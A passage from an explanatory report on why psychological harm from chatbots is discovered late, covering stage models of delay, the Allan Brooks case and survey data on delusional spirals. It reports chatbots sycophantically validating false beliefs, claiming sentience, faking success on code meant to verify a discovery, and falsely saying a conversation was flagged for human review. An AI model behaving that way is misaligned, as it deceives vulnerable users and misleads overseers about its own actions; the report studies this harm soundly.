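# Why psychological harm from conversational AI is discovered late

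## What discovery latency means and how delay is divided into stages

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI reply to users in ordinary language and can keep a conversation going for months. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, mostly without incident. Since 2025, however, journalists, clinicians and lawyers have described a minority of users who came to hold false beliefs during long conversations, or who withdrew from family and friends. Some of these users saw nothing wrong while it was happening.

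Discovery latency is the time between the start of a harm and the moment when someone recognises it as harm and connects it to its cause. People harmed by a chatbot may not know it, partly because the harm can affect the judgement they would need to notice it. This delay matters to anyone who has to decide whether a model is safe, because developers and regulators learn about harm largely from people who complain, seek treatment or sue, and they won't learn about it this way until someone recognises the harm.

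User ratings can miss harm that users recognise only later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It described about 50 cases in which users had adopted false beliefs that the chatbot validated, and had then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs of adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users who sent messages the chatbot had written often regretted it immediately, and such conversations scored below average. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who came to regret a belief a month later, as would a developer who relies on ratings.

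### Which harms

The harms at issue are delusional belief, dependence, withdrawal from other people and a changed sense of self. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. "Delusional spiral" is a descriptive term, not a diagnosis, for a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. The researchers avoid the press's term "AI psychosis" because psychosis is a broader condition that can include hallucinations and disorganised thought.

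*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 185 accounts collected by a support group, gives a usable definition of dependence. It counts use as compulsive when a person has impaired control over it and either puts it before other activities or continues despite recognising harm. A person can therefore meet the definition without recognising any harm. Withdrawal also hinders discovery, because it removes the friends and relatives most likely to notice a change. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people whose sense of self had changed, and who had come to see themselves as saviours with a task to perform.

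A fraud or a car crash is different because it has a date. A fraud victim may also find out late, but anyone can check the date of the bank transfer afterwards. Medical symptoms show a similar contrast. *Factors related with symptom duration until diagnosis and treatment*, a study of bowel cancer, notes that patients may date an acute symptom such as rectal bleeding quite precisely, but it questions the dates they give for symptoms in general.

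### Sycophancy and insight

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the facts. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers can encourage it by accident when they train models on human approval. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy.

A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful person. Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot endorses true ideas 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. Each endorsement should then multiply the odds by four. After three endorsements, which the user treats as independent, the odds have gone from 1:9 to 64:9, or about 88%. But if the chatbot endorses everything, its agreement carries no information, and the correct estimate is still 10%, even though the user did the arithmetic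 correctly.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) makes this kind of argument with a formal model. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot can cause delusional spiraling even in an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary reasoner who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Warning users about sycophancy lowers the modeled risk but doesn't remove it. The result doesn't measure how often real people spiral, but it counts against the view that failing to notice is simply carelessness.

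In psychiatry, insight is a person's awareness that their beliefs or experiences may be symptoms. Morrin and colleagues found loss of insight in 22% of the accounts by affected people and in 60% of those by relatives, partners and friends. They suggest that people without insight are less likely to recognise or report their condition, or that relatives write in about more severe cases. Both could be true. Anyone who describes their own loss of insight has presumably recovered some of it, so first-hand accounts will tend to leave out people who are still convinced of their beliefs.

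### The stages

The stage models come from medicine, where researchers have long asked why patients see a doctor late. In 1979 Safer and colleagues divided the time before a consultation into appraisal delay (deciding that a symptom means illness), illness delay (deciding that the illness needs professional care) and utilisation delay (getting to the consultation after that decision). In 1995 Andersen and colleagues split utilisation delay into behavioural delay, which ends when the person decides to act, and scheduling delay, which ends at the appointment. They also added treatment delay, which runs from the first appointment to the start of treatment.

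To see how well this scheme fits real patients, Walter, Webster and colleagues (2012) screened 13,392 abstracts for *The Andersen Model of Total Patient Delay* and found only eight cancer studies that had applied the scheme. The evidence for appraisal delay and treatment delay was strong. Illness delay was hard to tell apart from appraisal delay, and behavioural delay was often too short to detect, which contradicts the common assumption that people stay away from doctors mainly out of denial. The reviewers proposed four intervals instead, now known as the Model of Pathways to Treatment: appraisal, help-seeking, diagnostic and pre-treatment. They also objected to the word "delay", which implies fault and is often inaccurate.

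Discovering chatbot harm involves some extra stages, because a doctor can treat a patient without ever asking about a chatbot, and a developer cannot respond to a case that nobody has reported.

| Interval | What it measures | Nearest medical interval | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset to recognition | Time until the person, or someone close, sees that something is wrong | Appraisal | The person in hindsight; relatives, if still in contact |
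| Recognition to presentation | Time until first contact with a doctor, helpline, support group or authority | Help-seeking | The person and family; the service sees only the end |
| Presentation to attribution | Time until someone judges that the chatbot contributed | Diagnostic, in part | Clinicians or support groups, if they ask about chatbot use |
| Attribution to report | Time until an account reaches a developer, regulator or researcher | None | Whoever makes the report |
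| Report to institutional response | Time until the institution acts | None | The institution, and outsiders if it publishes |

The stages in the early rows are the hardest to measure. *The relative length of the patient and the primary care interval*, a study of 28 cancers, says of its own data that researchers can take the doctor's interval from medical records fairly easily, while the patient's interval depends on the patient noticing the symptom and reporting its duration accurately.

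People do not always pass through the stages in order. Some rectal cancer patients in the review by Walter and colleagues saw a doctor while still believing their condition was benign, so presentation came before recognition. *Patient understanding of moles and skin cancer, and factors influencing presentation* found that patients merged or skipped stages, and suggested giving other people a larger place in the model. This suits chatbot cases, where a relative may be the first to recognise the problem.

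*I never thought to bring them up to the doctor*, a study of young adults with cancer, reports that during appraisal people sometimes search online or talk to others about whether a bodily change is normal. A chatbot user may put that question to the chatbot. If the chatbot is sycophantic, its answer can lengthen the appraisal interval, a cause of delay with no obvious counterpart in cancer.

Attribution should be a separate stage because a person can recognise a problem without identifying its cause. *Care-seeking behavior of Japanese gynecological cancer survivors suffering from adverse effects* describes women who did not connect their symptoms with their earlier cancer treatment, while those who had been told what to expect sought appropriate care. An early attribution can also be wrong. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous warns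 that any case involving AI now gets the label "AI psychosis", even though press accounts may omit a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context. Lost sleep and isolation can also push a predisposed person into psychosis.

### One invented case, several latencies

Consider an imaginary woman who uses a chatbot to study her late father's notebooks.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from 1 February |
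|---|---|---|
| 10 January | She begins talking to the chatbot every night | −22 |
| 1 February | She first states as fact that the notebooks hold a coded message for her; the chatbot agrees | 0 |
| 20 March | Her brother sees that she has stopped sleeping and returning calls, and blames grief | 47 |
| 15 May | She sees a doctor about insomnia and does not mention the chatbot | 103 |
| 1 August | She rereads an old conversation, doubts the message and connects her belief to the chatbot | 181 |
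| 1 October | She reports the episode to the developer | 242 |
| 1 December | The developer opens a safety review | 303 |

Measured from 1 February, recognition took 47 days if the brother's observation counts, or 181 if only her own does. A clinic would record presentation at 103 days. Discovery latency is 181 days, because nobody had connected the harm to the chatbot before August. The developer would count 61 days, from the report to its review. All of these figures are correct, so the same case can be described as taking two months or ten.

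The visit to the doctor may even have lengthened the delay. *Patients' Experiences of Cancer Diagnosis as a Result of an Emergency Presentation* found that sound advice for a seemingly minor complaint could, without the doctor knowing, keep patients from coming back. Good advice about insomnia could have the same effect here.

### Cases that have not arrived yet

The imaginary case has every date filled in. A researcher counting real cases has to stop on some day, when many people have already been harmed but have not yet reported it. Statisticians call the resulting gap right truncation.

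Suppose a chatbot harms exactly 100 people a month from January to June. Of each month's 100, 20 report in the same month and another 20 in each of the next four months. A count on 30 June gives:

| Month of onset | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reported by 30 June | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Harm has not changed since February, but it seems to have dropped by four-fifths, and the developer might credit a software update in March. The delays also look shorter than they are. They average two months across all 600 people but only one and a half among the 400 who have reported, because the 400 leave out people who were harmed in recent months and are slow to report.

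Similar truncation may affect the 185 accounts. The onset dates cluster in the second and third quarters of 2025, and the survey closed on 2 February 2026. Someone whose trouble began in December had at most about two months to recognise it and fill in the form. This could account for some of the fall after September, but not for the rise before it. Morrin and colleagues suggest growing chatbot use and changes in ChatGPT in April 2025 as possible reasons for the cluster. Only 86 of the 185 accounts included a month and year of onset, so the pattern is based on limited data.

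### Dating the start

Many of the others may have had no date to give. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that risk in chatbot use rarely appears at a single tipping point and usually accumulates over days or weeks. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a state in which events already feel connected and significant, although no specific delusion has formed. Whether the harm has begun at that point depends partly on how harm is defined.

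Cancer researchers have the same trouble with milder symptoms. In *The Aarhus statement*, a set of agreed research standards, Weller, Vedsted and colleagues (2012) list four things that "date of first symptom" can mean: the first bodily change a person noticed, the first symptom, the point at which the person saw a reason to consult a professional, or the first alarming symptom. They ask researchers to state which one they used, and warn that patients usually supply the date from memory. *A qualitative exploration of the use of calendar landmarking instruments* examines one remedy, calendar landmarking, in which interviewers help people date a symptom by relating it to private or public events. This can improve recall, but it cannot identify a starting moment if there wasn't one.

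Chat logs help more. ChatGPT's export format puts a time on every message, and at least four of the logs that Moore and colleagues collected span more than a year. But the date of a message doesn't establish the user's state of mind at that time, since two people can write similar things in very different conditions. Someone also has to decide which message counts as the first delusional one. Moore and colleagues had a language model score messages from 0 to 10 and, for most categories, counted scores of seven or more as positive. A stricter threshold could put the onset later. When they checked 560 of the model's judgements across all categories, human reviewers, by majority vote, rejected 116 of its 299 positive findings. One such error early in a log would move the apparent onset by weeks or months.

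The onset of gradual harm is therefore better given as a range of dates than as a single day. The imaginary woman's trouble began between 10 January, when the nightly conversations started, and 20 March, when her brother saw the change, so her discovery latency was between 134 and 203 days.

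## Allan Brooks: a three-week delusion and how it ended

Unlike most cases, the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, has a dated record. In 2025 Brooks gave The New York Times a full export of his ChatGPT conversations, and the newspaper published its analysis that August. DT Next reprinted the article under license as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, then studied the full conversations. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes what Adler found, and the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces long passages of Adler's essay. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, and his lawyers quote dated messages in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). The quoted messages are evidence of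 what Brooks read, but the lawyers' claims about OpenAI's motives and knowledge are allegations.

### From pi to national security

On 6 May 2025, Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorising 300 digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms and got a correct answer. He had used the chatbot for about two years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and had come to trust it. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When he said that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, identified this as the point where the replies became flattering.

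Over the following days, Brooks and the chatbot developed a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers "emerge" over time. He subscribed for $20 a month in the first week and named the chatbot Lawrence on the fifth day. Then ChatGPT told him that a simulation based on the theory had broken the encryption that protects payments and private messages. Brooks sent warnings that ChatGPT had drafted to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. He also came to believe that he had found a message from aliens and that ChatGPT was sentient, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

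The Times reporters counted 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. His lawyers allege "over ten hours per day", which is consistent with that count. The accounts disagree about how long the episode lasted. Adler wrote that it was nearly a month, and the lawyers give both 21 days and four weeks. But the lawyers also quote a message from the evening of 24 May in which ChatGPT already treats the discovery as false, so the belief lasted 18 days at most. The longer figures probably include some of the aftermath.

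The word "delusion" is debatable here. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered Brooks's cannabis use significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July told the reporters he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. In psychiatry, a delusion resists contrary evidence, but Brooks kept looking for such evidence and gave up the belief when he found some.

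### Why the reality checks failed

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, by the Times reporters' count, and it reassured him every time. The best-documented exchanges are these:

| When | Brooks's doubt | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May, around midnight | Whether he sounded crazy or delusional | "Not even remotely crazy", with a list of innovators who had no formal degrees |
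| 13 May, about 3 a.m. | Whether the discovery existed only inside a role play | It was real, and he had already "cracked 1024-bit keys" |
| 19 May, late afternoon | His brother thought he was having some sort of mania | His brother had not seen the whole process |
| Shortly before the end | Whether the whole thing was a hallucination | "The work is sound" |

Even weak reassurances add up if a person treats each one as new evidence. Suppose someone gives a theory a 1% chance and treats each reassurance as 1.1 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If they also treat the reassurances as independent, 50 of them raise the odds from 1:99 to about 117:99, or 54%. But 50 of these answers were worth little more than one, because they all came from the same program with the same history.

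ChatGPT generates each reply partly from the conversation so far. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to a scene. By 13 May, the conversation contained a week of text that treated the discovery as real. Opening a new chat might not have helped, because a memory feature let ChatGPT draw on earlier ones. The Times dates this feature to February 2025, and the lawyers date an enhanced version to April. In Nature Mental Health, Dohnány and colleagues describe the general pattern as a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases strengthen each other.

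Brooks also asked for proof, but that came from ChatGPT too. It first wrote real programs to attack the encryption, and when these made little progress it reported success anyway, which Brooks did not have the training to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao told the Times that a language model will often "just cheat" when asked to verify something with code.

ChatGPT also interpreted other people's responses for Brooks. Almost nobody answered his warnings, though one mathematician at a US federal agency wrote back to ask for proof. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings, so the lack of replies seemed to confirm the discovery. It also told him that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". When his brother objected, ChatGPT listed Brooks's own requests for peer review and verification among its reasons why he was not delusional.

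His friends were not much help either. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, replied to an early screenshot with "You might be onto something!" and was drawn in too. Louis could see that Brooks's obsession was unhealthy, but he also thought they might get rich.

### The second chatbot

Michigan Public reports that Brooks began to doubt his theory when nobody responded. After ChatGPT again assured him that the theory was sound, he described the discoveries to Gemini, a Google chatbot he used for work. Gemini replied that the chance they were true was "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

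The Times reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages of context, and asked for the next reply. Wherever in the conversation they started, both chatbots responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, all three affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Gemini's answer to Brooks himself therefore does not show that it has better judgement in general. His question worked because he put the whole story into a first message, so Gemini had no earlier conversation to continue.

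Later research also found that conversation history affects some chatbots' replies more than others'. 404 Media reported on a test that compared chatbots' replies at the first message of a delusional conversation, after 50 turns and after 116. GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT in 2025, at first denied being conscious but by the end wrote "I am becoming". The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the lowest risk. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also warns that each reply may look benign while the whole conversation indicates that a user is becoming psychotic.

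Brooks went back and confronted ChatGPT. It defended the discovery at first, but after a long exchange it agreed that none of it was real. This reversal was no better evidence than the earlier reassurances, because ChatGPT was again agreeing with what Brooks believed. His lawyers allege that these late messages indicate OpenAI was aware of what he was going through, but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of what a company's staff know.

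### From recognition to report

Brooks's discovery latency was short, between 6 and 18 days. The harm began between 6 May and 13 May, by which time ChatGPT was telling him that he had broken encryption keys. He was still defending his supposed discovery on 19 May and had given it up by the evening of 24 May. He blamed ChatGPT as soon as he saw that the discovery was false, so the latency ends when he gave up the belief. His brother had noticed something wrong by 19 May.

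Brooks found it harder to get OpenAI's attention. He first asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, and it replied that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review. Neither claim was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Adler had worked at the company for four years, yet he found the messages convincing enough to ask OpenAI about them. A user who believed them would have had no reason to complain again.

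Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. According to Adler, the team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Brooks answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and received a generic message about hallucinations. A support agent eventually wrote that the case pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks also posted about it on Reddit, which is how the Times found him. The article appeared on 8 August, 76 days after the message of 24 May. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has the same date.

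OpenAI could have found the problem without waiting for Brooks. Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers, which are automated tools that label text, on one conversation containing more than 200 ChatGPT messages. They flagged 83% of the messages for over-validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that the user was unique. The rates varied between conversations, so these figures do not describe the whole transcript. Adler told Nolan that the tools could detect the behaviour but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

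### Nineteen other users

One transcript cannot show whether Brooks's experience was typical. Moore and colleagues studied 19 users, whose chat logs they collected between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped found. Journalists referred some of the participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 53 labels for what a message contains, then cut them to 28. A language model applied the labels, using the three messages before each one as context.

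The coding was moderately reliable. Kappa, which measures agreement between labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.613 among the human reviewers and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. Some behaviours had much lower agreement. One was a chatbot misstating its own abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks it had flagged his conversation. The model's kappa with the reviewers on that behaviour was only 0.08, so counts of it are unreliable.

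The study's figure of more than 80% for sycophancy is also uncertain, because the chart cited for it and the project page give more than 70%. The category is also broad. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, which resembles what happened to Brooks. But 36.3% contained a summary of what the user had just written, which a good therapist might also offer. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so nobody can tell from these logs how unusual the rates are.

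Chatbots presented themselves as conscious or as having feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience.

The median conversation had 14 messages and the average about 82, so a few very long ones account for much of the material. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations, apparently by more than 50%. This doesn't establish that such messages keep people talking. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position, for example halfway through, where a long conversation always has more messages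 left than a short one. The result could mean only that long conversations contain more declarations of love and talk of sentience. They accept that the causation could run in either direction.

Brooks was unusual in writing to agencies about his supposed discovery. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved discussion of AI sentience, but in only two did the user feel a need to tell authorities about a discovery. By writing to agencies, Brooks gave outsiders a chance to show that his belief was false. Someone who believes that a chatbot loves them may never make a prediction that an outsider can contradict.

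### How users describe the break

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed members of an online community for 60 to 90 minutes each, starting in November 2025. Their first findings cover nine people. Participants had often begun with practical tasks, as Brooks had. Their work became more ambitious over time, and strong validation sometimes led them to see the chatbot as an "intellectual authority".

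Some participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including their families. One said they would not stop using chatbots "because I'm too productive with them". Behaviour that worried relatives could therefore look to the user like a good period at work. Another participant already suspected a spiral but still took the question to the chatbot, much as Brooks did with his reality checks, saying, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral."

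The interviewees called the end "the break", and described it with words such as "stupid" and "I was just wrong". People who see what happened as their own mistake have recognised a false belief, but may see no reason to report the product. Brooks also felt shame and embarrassment, but he reported it anyway. With only nine people and short quotations, Yang and colleagues cannot tell how often shame stops people from reporting.

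### Routes out

To escape the delusion, Brooks needed both a failed prediction and a second source that had played no part in it. The failed prediction took time to have any effect because there was no obvious point at which silence counted as failure, and ChatGPT kept supplying reasons for the silence. The second source worked quickly, but only because Brooks had begun to doubt and went looking for one.

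A man in New York state, whom Michigan Public calls by his middle name, James, came out of his own delusion by reading the Times article about Brooks. James had come to believe that ChatGPT was alive and had spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. His conversations took place at around the same time as Brooks's, and in August he was still convinced. A few paragraphs into the article, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." An argument about his own chatbot would have given him something to defend, but the article was about someone else, and he made the comparison himself. The article also named the cause, so he understood what had happened to him and what had caused it at the same time.

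James could not have recognised himself in the article before it appeared on 8 August, however long his trouble with the chatbot had gone on. If many people learn from the press what happened to them, reported cases will cluster after a big story even when the harm began at different times.

Relatives often notice early, but their warnings do not always end the delusion. Brooks's brother failed to convince him on 19 May. The belief ended within five days, so the warning may have helped, although neither Brooks nor the reporters credit it. Other families have had less success. A Human Line moderator known as Dex told Michigan Public that his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, and that he has given up hope of reconnecting with her. James's friends could not have warned him, because he had kept the extent of the project secret.

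A hospital stay separates a person from the chatbot, at least for a while, but it doesn't necessarily end the belief. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who says that weeks of ChatGPT conversations led him to attempt suicide. He had told the chatbot that he feared he was delusional. Within days of waking up in hospital, he logged back in, and ChatGPT allegedly tried to draw him back. He couldn't face reading the logs for six months.

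Medical care can also come well before anyone identifies the chatbot as a cause. The Pulitzer Center describes a man named Jim who had a psychotic episode and later read about similar cases. He told the mental health worker supporting his recovery what he had learned, and the worker agreed that his experience fitted a growing number of cases linked to chatbots.

The Human Line group began with such a hospital case. A relative of Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson found little help, so he searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. Of the ten or so who answered, six described a death or a hospital stay. Because he was looking for cases like his relative's, the replies can't be used to estimate how often spirals end in death or hospitalization.

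The group now has around 200 members, both former users and relatives, who meet on Discord in text channels and weekly calls. Its moderators say it does not replace therapy, but it does offer disagreement from people who have been through the same thing, which a sycophantic chatbot cannot. Dex says that some members who have just come out of a spiral still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets relatives. But James thinks contact between the two helps, because someone who is half out can hear from a relative where the spiral leads. People may therefore still be coming to recognize the delusion for some time after they break from it. The group has also collected accounts through a survey.

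### The people who are missing

This evidence comes disproportionately from people who came out of their delusions and were willing to talk about them. Brooks asked whether he was delusional on the first night, more than two weeks before the delusion ended. He also had access to another chatbot and was used to writing to strangers for work. Someone who never doubts will not ask for a reality check or a second opinion. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were only those willing and able to report harm, and they excluded logs without evidence of delusions.

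Not all the evidence comes from users who noticed the harm themselves. Relatives supplied some of the logs, and one of the 19 users had died by suicide. Dex described his wife, and a woman called Marie described her mother's close relationship with a chatbot. The wife and the mother may still see nothing wrong. Such second-hand accounts are the nearest thing to evidence about users who have not noticed a problem, but they exist only where a relative is close enough to see it and worried enough to speak.

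People who recovered quickly are probably missing from the known cases as well. The Times reporters quoted in *Chatbot Psychosis* write that some users were caught up for only a few hours. Few of them would have had a reason to join a support group or hand over their chat logs. The known cases leave out both very short episodes and those that have not ended, so their average length could be too high or too low.

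The number of missing cases could be large. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. The estimate is uncertain and includes people whose illness has nothing to do with a chatbot. But if even one in a hundred of them were a case like Brooks's, that would be 5,600 people, 28 times the membership of the Human Line group.

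## What 185 reports of harm and the clinical case reports show about timing

Besides chat logs, the Human Line Project has collected written accounts of harm. Almost half describe someone other than the writer, so they include some people who still see nothing wrong. The group ran a form on its website from 7 August 2025, the day before the Times article about Brooks appeared, until 2 February 2026. It received 137 responses from people writing about themselves and 100 from people writing about someone else. Morrin and colleagues, at King's College London, removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Of the second-hand writers, 40 were first-degree relatives and 27 were partners.

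Pairs of raters with clinical experience read the accounts and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. The published figures count only "present", so a percentage may be low because few writers thought to mention the feature. The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. They agreed only moderately about delusions (a kappa of 0.52), perhaps because short accounts written afterwards often omit how firmly the person held a belief. Nobody could verify the diagnoses, and everyone who wrote in had chosen to report harm. The survey therefore can't show how common such harm is, or that chatbots caused it.

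### Twelve months of use, four months of symptoms

The study gives the length of chatbot use and the length of symptoms, but not the time it took to discover the harm. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months across 64 accounts, with the middle half between 5 and 24 months. The median length of symptoms was 4 months across 84 accounts, with the middle half between 1.5 and 9 months.

Length of use is measured from the first conversation, which may come long before any harm. Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years when his delusion began, so his length of use would have been recorded as roughly 24 months, even though the delusion lasted 18 days at most.

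The length of symptoms is measured from closer to when the harm began, but it ends when the symptoms stop or someone fills in the form, and recognition can come before or after the symptoms stop. A woman might see in the second week that her husband is ill, although he stays ill for four months. Another person might recover after four months and blame the chatbot only a year later. Both cases would be recorded as four months. Symptoms were still going on in 30 of the 185 accounts, so some of the recorded durations are probably incomplete and the true median may be longer.

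The median length of use and the median length of symptoms describe mostly different people. Users supplied 59 of the 64 lengths of use, while relatives, partners and friends supplied 67 of the 84 lengths of symptoms. It would therefore also be a mistake to treat the eight-month difference between the medians as a period of harmless use before the symptoms.

A survey could measure discovery latency by recording when the trouble started, when anyone first noticed that something was wrong, and when anyone first blamed the chatbot. The form for relatives had only one question about dates, "When did this happen?", with an empty box for the answer.

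### What users report and what relatives report

The two groups of writers reported some features at very different rates. Isolation differed by 53.9 percentage points, the largest gap in the study, and loss of insight by 37.9. Other features hardly differed, and a few were more common in the users' own accounts.

| Feature coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
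| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Seen by a health professional | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| Admitted to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Admitted involuntarily | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Lost insight could explain these gaps, but so could relatives writing in about worse cases. If severity were the whole explanation, the relatives' accounts should include many more hospital admissions than the users' own. They include barely any more, even though relatives had a box to tick for hospitalization. But admission is a crude measure of severity, and other figures suggest that the relatives' cases were worse. Intensive use, meaning most waking hours or repeated sessions of eight hours or more, appeared in 31.1% of the relatives' accounts and 14.7% of the users' own. Four of the relatives' accounts described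 a suicide, which no first-hand account could do.

The form may have widened the isolation gap. It included a direct question for relatives about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and it listed isolation again among the harms to tick. It had no question about insight, which raters had to judge from what people wrote, so a leading question can't explain the smaller gap in insight.

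People who wrote about themselves and people who wrote about someone else also each saw only part of the harm. A wife notices that her husband no longer talks to her, but she may not know that he has tried and failed to stop using the chatbot. This would fit the higher figures for compulsive use and depression in the first-hand accounts.

The first-hand and second-hand accounts also describe different people. The median age was 30 in the first-hand accounts and 38 in the second-hand ones, and 12 of the 13 minors were writing about themselves. To tell how much of the gap comes from lost insight, researchers would need a user and a relative to describe the same episode separately.

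The accounts suggest that relatives often recognise a problem while it is still going on. Relatives described ongoing symptoms in 24 of their 90 accounts, compared with 6 of the 95 accounts by users. All eight accounts that mentioned recovery came from users.

### A peak that a survey can make by itself

The 86 onset dates, most of them between April and September 2025, came from 33 users and 53 relatives, partners or friends. The peak could be connected with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company itself called too sycophantic, but the survey period could also produce a peak. Right truncation lowers the count for the later months, and the survey's opening date lowers it for the earlier ones, because people who were ready to report in March 2025 could not yet do so.

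Suppose that chatbots harm exactly 100 people every month and no model ever changes. After the harm begins, 20 of each month's 100 are ready to report two months later, 20 more after three months, and so on up to six months, which makes an average delay of four months. They fill in a form if one is open at that point and otherwise never do. A survey that runs from August to January would then collect these reports:

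| Month harm began (2025) | Months in which people are ready to report | Reports collected |
|---|---|---|
| January | March–July | 0 |
| February | April–August | 20 |
| March | May–September | 40 |
| April | June–October | 60 |
| May | July–November | 80 |
| June | August–December | 100 |
| July | September–January | 100 |
| August | October–February | 80 |
| September | November–March | 60 |
| October | December–April | 40 |
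| November | January–May | 20 |
| December | February–June | 0 |

Of the survey's 600 reports, 480 (80%) date the harm to the second and third quarters. The peak is about four months before the middle of the survey period.

The real effect is probably weaker than this. Someone who was ready to report in March could still have found the form in August, and some people surely did. The four-month delay is also an assumption, because nobody has measured how long people take to report. But two other things add to the effect. People remember the month of a recent event better than the month of an old one, and the chart leaves out accounts without a month and year. The August 2025 press coverage would also have reached many people whose trouble was recent.

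A second survey a year later would help to show whether the update or the survey period caused the rise. People should still place the rise in April 2025 if the update caused it, but the peak should move to 2026 if the survey period did. Morrin and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

### Dated cases from hospitals

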